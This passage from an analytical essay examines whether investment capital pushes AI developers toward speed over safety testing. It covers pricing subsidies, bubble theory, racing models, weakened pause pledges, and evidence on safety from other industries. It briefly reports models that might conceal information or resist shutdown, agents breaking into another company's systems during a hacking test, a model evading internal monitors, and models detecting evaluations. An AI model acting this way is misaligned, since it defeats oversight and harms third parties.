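AI companies charge many customers by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, records that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens of input. Without the cut, Luna would have compared badly with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*

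A price cut is a subsidy only if the price ends up below cost, which depends on which costs count. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, relays reports that aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI's revenue grow by almost half in the third quarter, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. But much of OpenAI's spending goes on research. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 at about 81%. Since OpenAI paid Microsoft about $6 billion for serving customers that year, the total cost of revenue was probably around $7.5 billion, little more than half of OpenAI's revenue. On average, then, customers seem to have paid more than the direct cost of serving them, but not enough to also cover research and other expenses.

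Anthropic comes closer to covering all its costs. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, calculates that revenue was 1.72 times the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure. Since that spending includes more than serving customers, Anthropic's average price covers the cost of the computing needed to serve them.

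极客公园's *AI巨头的“Token补贴大战”，快打完了吗？* (2026) describes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which some subscription plans provided tokens worth up to 70 times the fee at list prices. Few subscribers use their full allowance, and list prices differ from the cost of providing the tokens. But even if list prices were ten times cost, the heaviest users of the most generous plan would still cost seven times what they pay. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing, so the price gives them no reason to leave until the product is worth almost nothing to them.

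Companies that pay by the token have started asking what they get for their money. 许's *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* reports that Uber used up its yearly token budget in the first four months of 2026, and that its chief operating officer could not yet see a link between rising use and better products. On 1 June, Microsoft moved its coding assistant GitHub Copilot from flat fees to usage-based charges, after reportedly losing over $20 a month on the average subscriber. These customers are questioning usefulness rather than safety, but they would be more likely to notice a failure that made the product less useful.

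The comparison with Uber is weak in other respects. Uber and Lyft ended up with the US ride-hailing market to themselves, whereas AI developers still have several strong rivals. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, which would make it hard to raise prices later. Early investors also did not cash out when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling about 24 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion, of the 980 million on offer, though they may sell more later.

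Customers' opinions also seem to affect revenue fairly quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with models that people disliked, customers' concerns about data retention, and a strong new model from OpenAI. OpenAI's price cuts and the time of year may also have contributed, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from customers' opinions of quality.

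### How a valuation can ignore bad news

Share prices can stay high even when many investors have doubts. Scheinkman and Xiong (2003), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, explain this by disagreement among investors in a market where it is hard to sell short. Pessimists can push a price down by selling short, which means borrowing a share, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less, but without short selling they can only avoid the share.

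Suppose two investors each think a share is worth 100. Next year each will independently revise that estimate to 120 or 80, with equal probability, and each will trust only their own estimate. An investor who had to keep the share would pay 100. But if the owner can resell it, the share will be worth 120 to at least one of them three times out of four. On average it will fetch 110, so either investor would pay 110 today. The extra 10 is a bubble, although neither investor is too optimistic on average. Scheinkman and Xiong show that even small disagreements can produce a significant bubble, along with heavy trading and volatile prices.

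In such a bubble, the price still reflects bad news that everyone accepts. If both investors cut their estimates by 5 after an accident, the price falls by 5. But the price can hide disputed news. If one investor now thinks the share is worth 80 and the other still thinks it is worth 120, it sells for 120. An accident can even raise the price by giving investors more to disagree about. In this example, if the accident lowers the average estimate to 97 but means that next year's estimates will be 30 above or below that, the share becomes worth 112. Many warnings about AI are disputed because investors can see the same test result and disagree about whether it matters.

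### Private companies and late listing

Outsiders can't short a private company's shares because they have none to borrow. Someone who thinks a developer is reckless can decline to invest, but that doesn't affect the price as long as enough other people want the shares. Prediction markets let people bet on Anthropic's value before it listed. Mowshowitz reports that the value implied by those bets fell by about 4% on the third-quarter news, but the bets did not set the terms on which the company raised money.

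Private shares also trade too rarely to fit the heavy trading in Scheinkman and Xiong's theory, so an investor hoping to find a more optimistic buyer usually depends on the next funding round. A large jump in valuation between rounds is not necessarily a bubble, because revenue may have grown at a similar rate. According to PitchBook and NVCA, Anthropic's pre-money valuation rose 157% in three months, from $350 billion to $900 billion. Its revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second.

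Until recently, outsiders often couldn't make even that comparison. Before Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed audited earnings, gross margin, cash flow and dependence on large customers among what investors still didn't know. PitchBook (2026) had to estimate Anthropic's gross margin, at about 44%, from data on computing. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because a journalist obtained them.

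A stock-market listing ends much of this secrecy, but companies can put off listing while private money is plentiful, as many unicorns did in the last boom. O'Reilly argues that this delays market discipline until the listing or later, and that founders and employees can sell some of their shares before the scrutiny begins. Anthropic was five years old and had raised about $125 billion by the time it published its accounts. OpenAI is now likely to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

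Anthropic's prospectus gave investors some quantifiable information about safety. Sacra reports that customers who broke the company's usage policy or commercial terms had brought in 5–7% of its revenue, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months. The company also warned that its models might conceal information or resist being shut down, and that a catastrophe could cost more than its insurance would cover. Mowshowitz still thinks it played down the dangers to sound like a normal business. Companies selling shares have a commercial reason to make their risks sound routine, even though they also have a legal reason to disclose them.

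Investors still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its IPO, about 50% more than private investors had in May, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A higher price wasn't guaranteed, since PitchBook and NVCA had noted that several other recent listings were priced below their last private round. It might mean that public investors examined the company and liked what they saw, but only about 5% of the company was on offer. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) shows that bubbles depend on how many shares people can trade, and that number is often small at first because insiders have agreed not to sell. The price may therefore become more informative as more shares reach the market.

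Shareholders who dislike what they learn can sell, but they cannot outvote the founders. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. This arrangement could prevent shareholders from blocking a costly safety decision or correcting a careless one.

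### Other ways to notice a failure

A low price may help a company discover failures because it brings in more users. Suppose a fault injures one user in 100,000. The chance that it injures at least one person is about 18% with 20,000 users and about 86% with 200,000. The company with more users is likely to hear of the fault sooner, but it also injures ten times as many people on average. Finding faults this way works for minor ones that users notice and report. It doesn't help with catastrophes, where the first report comes too late, or with fake intimate images, whose victims may not know which product made them.

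Large business customers can test a product before they rely on it. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, averaging about $2.2 million each. A customer spending that much can afford to look for wrong answers, security holes and leaks of its own data, and can compare several developers. It has less reason to check whether the model would help someone attack a third party. Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers spent about $230 each, too little to make careful testing worthwhile. Subsidies are therefore most likely to hide failures from a company when its customers are individuals on free or flat-fee plans, who can't test the product well and lose little by staying.

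Companies can also learn from how people use a product, whatever they pay for it. The customer who stays at a price of 20 may stop trusting the service with important work, and the company can see that in its records. But low prices encourage more use, so total use can grow while the product gets worse. Changes in how existing customers use the product at an unchanged price are more informative than total use.

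Even those records can mislead a company about harm to others. A fraudster who finds a chatbot helpful will use it more and may buy a bigger plan. Some of the customers behind that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue may have broken only commercial terms, but purchases by those who used the product to hurt people also counted as sales. Charging them the full cost would not have revealed the harm, because their payments would have looked the same as those of satisfied customers who harmed no one.

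## How investment can reward speed over caution

A developer that notices a possible danger in a new model must decide whether to hold the model back while it investigates. According to Premise 4, abundant capital makes developers less willing to wait.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer can test a model for *t* months before releasing it. The tests would cut the probability of a serious accident from *p*₀ to *p*₁. An accident would cost the developer *L*, and *c* is the cost of delay per month. Testing pays if

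(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L* > *tc*

Testing that cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 4% is worth $120 million to a developer that would lose $2 billion in the accident. That justifies up to four months of testing if delay costs $30 million a month, but only one month if delay costs $120 million a month. If the loss from an accident also rises fourfold, to $8 billion, the testing is worth $480 million and again justifies up to four months of delay.

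Abundant capital can raise both the loss from an accident and the loss from delay. Suppose the developer in the example is worth $10 billion. The $2 billion loss from an accident is then 20% of its value, and the $30 million loss from each month of delay is 0.3%. If investors now value the company at $40 billion and these percentages stay the same, both losses quadruple and the developer can justify as much testing as before. Capital therefore favours speed only if the percentage lost to delay grows faster than the percentage lost in an accident.

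Investment could reward speed over caution if investors also fund rivals that are ready to take a cautious developer's customers while it waits, or if they give lower valuations to companies that fall behind because they expect one company to dominate. Capital can also reduce a developer's losses from an accident, because backers may cover them and subsidised prices may keep disappointed customers from leaving.

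More cash lets a company survive a longer delay, but even a company that raises enormous sums may have little slack if it also spends faster. At the rate OpenAI expected to burn cash in 2026, the money it had raised by early November in its autumn round would last only about three months.

Developers can also cut a testing programme short. Suppose the first month of tests lowers the probability of an accident from 10% to 6.5%, the second to 4.9%, the third to 4.3% and the fourth to 4%. For a developer that would lose $2 billion in an accident, those months are worth $70 million, $32 million, $12 million and $6 million. It would test for two months if delay cost $30 million a month, for one month at $60 million, and not at all at $120 million. A moderate rise in the cost of delay would therefore shorten testing, and outsiders may not notice.

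All these figures leave out external harm. If the accident would also do $20 billion of damage to strangers, the tests would prevent $1.32 billion of expected damage in total, enough to justify 44 months at $30 million a month. (Customers who have to wait for the product lose something too, so the right answer is probably shorter.)

### A race between developers

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do, and they face the same choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

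A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions when *μ* is small.

The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level. A team that lowers its level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs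 it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Doubling the number of teams can therefore halve the safety level. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on how close the runner-up is. For example, when *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The runner-up could overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would make a disaster certain.

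The table shows the probability of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when *e* is 1.

| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, two teams | *μ* = 2, five teams | *μ* = 10, two teams | *μ* = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The danger also tends to increase when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners.

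More capital could change every input to the model. It can pay for additional teams, although the cost of matching the richest developers may keep others out. It raises *μ*, which makes the race safer, if one team can buy far more computing power than the rest, but lowers *μ* if investors give every team similar resources. Enmity may rise when investors value a company on the assumption that it will win, but fall when the same investors own shares in several developers. Companies also publicise their results to attract investors, which gives rivals more information. The model therefore supports Premise 4 most clearly if capital mainly adds evenly matched teams.

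The model has a single race with a single prize, while real developers release AI systems repeatedly and several can prosper. This makes the pressure to rush stronger in the model than in the AI industry. But a disaster in the model leaves every team with nothing, whereas real damage may fall mostly on people outside the industry, which would give real developers less reason to be cautious.

### Promises to pause

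Several developers once promised to stop work on a model if it became too dangerous. The expert panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped such promises, some by making a pause depend on competitors. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes. Readers can check the finding against the companies' own policies.

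Anthropic's change is the clearest. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves it free to continue.

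Google gradually weakened its commitment to pause work on dangerous models. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), the company wrote that if a model became dangerous before safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", so even then it had an alternative to pausing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said only that the response might include a hold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no clause about holding development. Google still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before it releases a dangerous model to the public, but it can develop the model further without the safeguards meant for public release.

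Meta's case is less certain. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said "we will stop development" if the company could not reduce a critical risk. The corresponding sentence in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* refers instead to a table of measures. That change alone doesn't establish that Meta has dropped its commitment to stop, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version more rigorous.

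OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added an exception under which the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The framework still commits OpenAI to halting development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

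OpenAI faced that situation within weeks of the panel's report. In July or early August 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It kept its largest planned training run on hold, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it reported "great cost and delays". Some work on Astra continued under stricter security.

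OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It had made the model better at refusing harmful requests and added monitoring. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

This episode is evidence against the idea that a rich developer in a race will never wait. It doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to a danger that threatened only people outside the company, since the break-in embarrassed OpenAI and the same weakness might have exposed its own systems. It also doesn't show whether 27 days was long enough.

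### Why the companies changed their promises

The companies mostly cite one another as the reason. Anthropic calls its change a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers "would set the pace" and the one that paused could no longer do leading safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Google similarly argues that some safeguards do little for society unless every leading developer adopts them.

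When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more specific reasons: its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the press oversimplified, but wasn't wrong, when it blamed competitive pressure.

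These reasons don't include investors. Their absence is only weak evidence that they played no part, because a company has little to gain from admitting that its shareholders want it to hurry.

Capital could still matter indirectly, by increasing the number of competitors. Suppose each developer of highly capable models has a 10% chance of lacking strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all competitors have strong safeguards is then 73% with three competitors and 39% with nine. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would therefore apply less often, and OpenAI would be more likely to have a reason to use its exception. Anthropic would also be less likely to have the clear lead that its other promise requires.

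Through these clauses, new money for one careless company could lower the standards of several careful ones, even if they received none of it. The decline doesn't have to be endless, because if a developer always stays more protective than its least careful rival, its standards can't fall below that rival's.

### Changes in testing time

Reports of shorter tests fit Premise 4 more directly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given testers six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, but was giving some testers less than a week for the newer o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

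OpenAI's framework from the same month explains that the company was releasing better models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with slower expert examinations when its safety advisers asked for them. Automated tests can check more in a day than a person can, so a week of testing in 2025 may have found more than a week in 2022. But a week of testing is still unlikely to replace everything that experts could learn in six months.

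Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in October 2024, when it lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. A large increase in computing would still trigger an assessment sooner. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval forced its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Less frequent testing can therefore be better testing, so the number of tests or days is a poor measure of caution.

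Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people produce biological weapons, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release has become less reliable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. When tests are less reliable, a month of testing reduces the probability of an accident in the release formula by less, so a developer has less reason to wait even if its cost of delay hasn't changed.

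Developers can use money to avoid some of this delay. OpenAI now runs automated monitors on its most capable models while they work, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A well-funded developer can afford such a precaution without postponing a release, which supports the view that capital pays for safety. But money can't speed up some tests, such as those that require growing cells in a laboratory. Abundant capital may therefore lead developers to prefer expensive precautions to slow ones, and to neglect dangers that only slow tests can reveal.

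A late safety report doesn't prove that a company cut its testing short. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" because Google had made public safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments. Publishing late deprives outsiders of the chance to object before release, but Google may have finished its own tests on time.

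### Is it the investors?

Governments, founders and customers could each have caused the same changes. Anthropic complains that US policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign ones may discourage pauses whether or not investors do. But OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 in the same political climate, so national rivalry can't fully determine what a developer does.

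Founders may also believe that it is safer for careful people to lead the field than to leave it to others, as in Anthropic's collective-action argument. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so they can't simply order them to hurry. But a founder who wants to stay in the lead needs money, and may release a model early to attract it. Investors also choose which founders to fund. If they prefer founders who believe in speed, that belief becomes more common at the leading companies, even if no investor asks anyone to skip a test.

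Customers are probably a large part of the reason developers favor speed over caution. Businesses can switch developers so easily that a developer that waits loses sales, however patient its shareholders are. Investors add to this pressure when they fund a rival's research or discounts.

Google and Meta pay for much of their AI work out of advertising profits, yet they changed their policies too, and Google clearly weakened its promise. Direct pressure from venture capital on the companies that receive it therefore can't be the whole cause. Venture capital could still have affected Google and Meta by making OpenAI and Anthropic stronger competitors. Google and Meta also have public shareholders who want them to succeed in AI.

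To separate investors' influence from other pressures, researchers would need to know when each developer finished training a model, how long it tested the model, and which problems remained at release. They could then compare testing before and after an unexpected change in funding. Suppose that after a surge of money, developers that depend on outside investors cut their average testing time from 60 days to 40, while developers with profitable parent companies cut theirs from 60 to 50. Rivals, customers and governments put pressure on both groups, so the first group's additional ten-day cut would be a rough estimate of the effect of receiving the money. This estimate would miss any effect that richer competitors had on the second group.

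The timing of funding rounds makes such comparisons difficult. OpenAI released Astra the same month it set out to raise $30 billion. It may have wanted a new model to show investors, or it may have chosen to raise money when it had one.

Contracts and internal messages would provide more direct evidence. For example, an investor might agree to pay a $500 million instalment only if the developer releases a model by December. Missing the deadline could cost the developer far more than the $120 million that testing was worth in the first example. If such terms are common, and managers cite them when they shorten tests, investors are directly rewarding speed.

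## Evidence from other industries on money and safety

Studies of factories, airlines and polluters mostly suggest that firms short of money tend to injure more people and release more toxic pollution, and that they improve when cash arrives. This is the best evidence for the view that money pays for safety, and it gives reason to doubt that scarcer money would make AI developers more careful. But it matters why the money arrives, because injuries at American metal mines rose when the metal became more valuable.

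### Injuries at firms that run short

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matches injury records from 2002 to 2009 at about 25,000 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. For the 7,918 workplaces that appear more than once, it compares injury rates at the same site in different years, allowing for trends in the site's industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work were 6.5% higher. Debt in the previous two years predicted injuries but later debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. However, the companies' cash showed no relation to injuries once the paper compared each workplace only with itself.

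Debt can rise for many reasons that also affect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed companies' cash without any obvious connection to injuries. They used three:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due suddenly had to find the money.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s. This changed how much cash oil producers had for their other businesses.

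In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar ones whose owners the event affected less or not at all. Injuries fell when companies gained cash and rose when they ran short of it. A one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets, changed injuries by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%. The tax windfall was much smaller and reduced injuries by between 2% and 3%. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt, where extra cash should matter most.

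The tax comparison is the most convincing of the three tests because the two groups' earlier trends were almost identical. The oil comparison is weaker because it uses only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 companies, and the credit crisis comparison is weaker because the two groups' injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis.

### Why safety is easy to cut

A safer workplace pays for itself over years, but a company with a debt payment due soon cannot wait that long, so it may economise on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000, partly because workers want higher wages for dangerous jobs. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Oregon employers who survived longer than their safer competitors.

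The benefits of safety spending are also hard to see. Suppose an inspection programme costs $1 million a year and removes a 1-in-200 yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company $300 million. The programme is worth $1.5 million a year, so the company should keep it. But a manager who drops it saves $1 million immediately and has a 95% chance of avoiding such an accident for the next ten years. By then the manager has probably left the job with a reputation for controlling costs.

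An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. As Cohn and Wardlaw recount, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An AI developer that is short of cash has similar choices. Its customers complain the same day if it rents too few servers, but probably nobody outside the company notices if it stops testing whether its model would help somebody make a weapon.

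### Airlines and toxic waste

Low profits may put customers at risk too. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower, which at early-1980s rates is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relation became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that good managers produce both profits and safety.

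The relation between profits and accidents seemed strongest among the smaller airlines. For the largest airlines, profits had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less freedom to cut corners. Reports of less serious incidents showed a similar pattern, except that the largest airlines reported more incidents when profits were higher. That may reflect reporting more than safety, since a careful airline may report more of its own mistakes.

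Toxic waste is closer to the harm at issue in AI, because it injures people who have no dealings with the factory. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that US companies released less of it when money became easier to get. They used government records for 1990 to 2014 and studied three sources of extra money: the 2004 tax holiday again, a rise in the value of property that firms could borrow against, and a surge of investment into mutual funds, which temporarily raised some companies' share prices and let them sell new shares. Releases fell by between 8% and 18%, according to Xu and Kim's summary. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, also found that firms took more environmental responsibility after a change in US monetary policy made it easier to raise money.

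The mutual fund result is particularly hard to reconcile with the argument against abundant capital. The companies became cleaner when investors were paying temporarily inflated prices for their shares, as investors may also do in an AI boom.

Still, the companies spent their money where pollution would cost them most. Plants in areas that failed federal air-quality standards, where the rules are stricter, released 30% less pollution than plants elsewhere. Companies short of money moved their clean-up spending towards those areas and polluted more where the rules were looser. Small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, reacted more strongly to a shortage of money than large ones. So money made the biggest difference where enforcement was weak, but some threat of punishment presumably remained even there. A firm with no legal liability might not spend spare cash on protecting other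 people.

### Owners with little left to lose

A shortage of money can also make risk attractive. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that the owners of an indebted company may prefer risky projects, because they keep the gains while lenders bear much of the loss. This incentive is strongest when the owners' stake is already nearly worthless.

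AI start-ups have few lenders, but the same conflict can arise between founders and investors. Suppose investors own 40% of a start-up and are entitled to the first $400 million from any sale. The best offer is now $300 million, so the founders would get nothing from selling. They could instead rush out an untested product that has a 10% chance of making the company worth $1 billion and a 90% chance of leaving it worth $100 million. On average the company would be worth $190 million, which is $110 million less than the offer, but the founders would have a 10% chance of receiving $600 million. Harm to users wouldn't deter them unless they could be held personally liable.

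A boom followed by a slump could put many companies in this position, because their investors' claims would date from the boom while the offers would come during the slump.

There is little direct evidence that distressed firms gamble with safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study in which Georges Dionne and colleagues found some link between debt and airline accidents, but only at carriers that owed more than they owned. The gambling theory predicts this, but such an airline is also short of cash for maintenance, and it is hard to separate the two explanations using accident records. The difference matters because new money can pay for overdue maintenance, but gambling stops only when the people in charge have something to lose again.

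### Studies that found something else

Some researchers have found no relation between money and safety, or that debt does some good. Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, examined 5,492 government safety inspections at 793 US plants between 1972 and 1987. More profitable companies had better records, but companies with more debt generally did too, possibly because managers who fear bankruptcy take extra care to avoid an accident that would cause it. Cohn and Wardlaw, discussing the version published in 2003, object that the sample was small and that it measured broken rules rather than injuries. A firm might save money in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule. Cohn and Wardlaw's own study deserves more weight because it is larger and counts injuries, but the effect of debt is less settled than the effect of profits.

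*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) analysed more than a thousand federal inspections. According to Golbe and Filer, Feinstein judged the plant owners' finances by their bond ratings and found no evidence that economic incentives affected safety. Nuclear power may be a special case because federal regulators watch the plants closely. Also, state regulators at the time generally let electricity companies charge customers enough to cover approved costs, so a company with a poor bond rating may still have had money for safety.

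The relation between money and safety may also be curved, in which case a test for a straight-line relation can miss it. Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, found a curved relation between the owners' profit growth and the plants' violations and reliability. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found another among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, the airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. Accidents were most likely close to the goal, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether managers reached it. This also counts against the idea that airlines in trouble usually gamble.

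### A bigger prize for output

None of these studies separates having more money from having more to gain by producing quickly. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) does so for US metal mines, using quarterly records from 1983 to 2015 on about 1,750 mines producing gold, copper, uranium and other metals. World markets set the prices of these metals, and no American mine is big enough to move them, so a price rise gives a mine more money for reasons unrelated to how it is run.

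In their model, a mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

*pq* − κ*A*(*q*, *T*, *E*) − *RE*

where *p* is the price of the metal, *A* the number of accidents, κ what each accident costs the mine, and *R* the cost of financing a unit of equipment. Safety training, *T*, takes workers away from production, so it falls as output rises. A higher price makes the mine more creditworthy, which lowers *R*. The effect of the price on accidents is therefore

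d*A*/d*p* = (∂*A*/∂*q*)(d*q*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*T*)(d*T*/d*p*) + (∂*A*/∂*E*)(d*E*/d*p*)

Digging more and in riskier places causes more accidents (the first term), as does cutting training to make time for digging (the second). Better equipment prevents some accidents (the third). We can't tell from theory alone whether the added accidents outnumber the prevented ones. If a mine gets more money without a higher price for its output, only the equipment term changes, so the mine should become safer.

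The table shows roughly what happened in the quarter after a 10% rise in the price of a mine's own metal.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Employees | +2.4% |
| Hours worked | +3.3% |
| Injuries and illnesses per full-time worker | +1.5% |
| Violations found at routine inspections | +1.3% |
| Violations that inspectors blamed on high negligence | +0.5% |

Newly hired workers account for part of the increase, but injuries also rose among people who had been at the mine for more than six months. Injuries that killed, disabled or kept someone off work rose too, so the increase was not just workers reporting more minor injuries when their jobs felt secure. The increase was larger in underground mines, which can expand more easily than open pits with fixed boundaries, although the difference is only marginally significant.

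To isolate the effect of cash, Charles and colleagues looked at mines whose owner also produced a different metal. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver gives it more cash to spend at the gold mine but doesn't make an hour of digging for gold more valuable. A 10% rise in the average price of the metals from the owner's other mines reduced injuries by about 0.2%. The result held when those other mines were in different counties, so worker transfers probably don't explain it. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company didn't produce had no effect.

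At these mines, a 10% rise in the price of their own metal increased injuries by about 1.2%. If all the company's metals rose by 10% together, injuries would still go up by about 1%, because the rise in the other metals' prices would offset only about a sixth of the increase. Nobody knows how much of the silver money reached the gold mine, and the company might have sent safety managers there instead of cash, so we can't conclude that a dollar of cash prevents a sixth as many injuries as a dollar of extra incentive to produce causes.

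Coal mines face the same trade-off. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* examines what mines did after a disaster elsewhere in their state made accidents look more costly. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18% to 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The mines became safer but gave up some coal, which is a larger loss when coal prices are higher.

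### Which kind of money an AI boom brings

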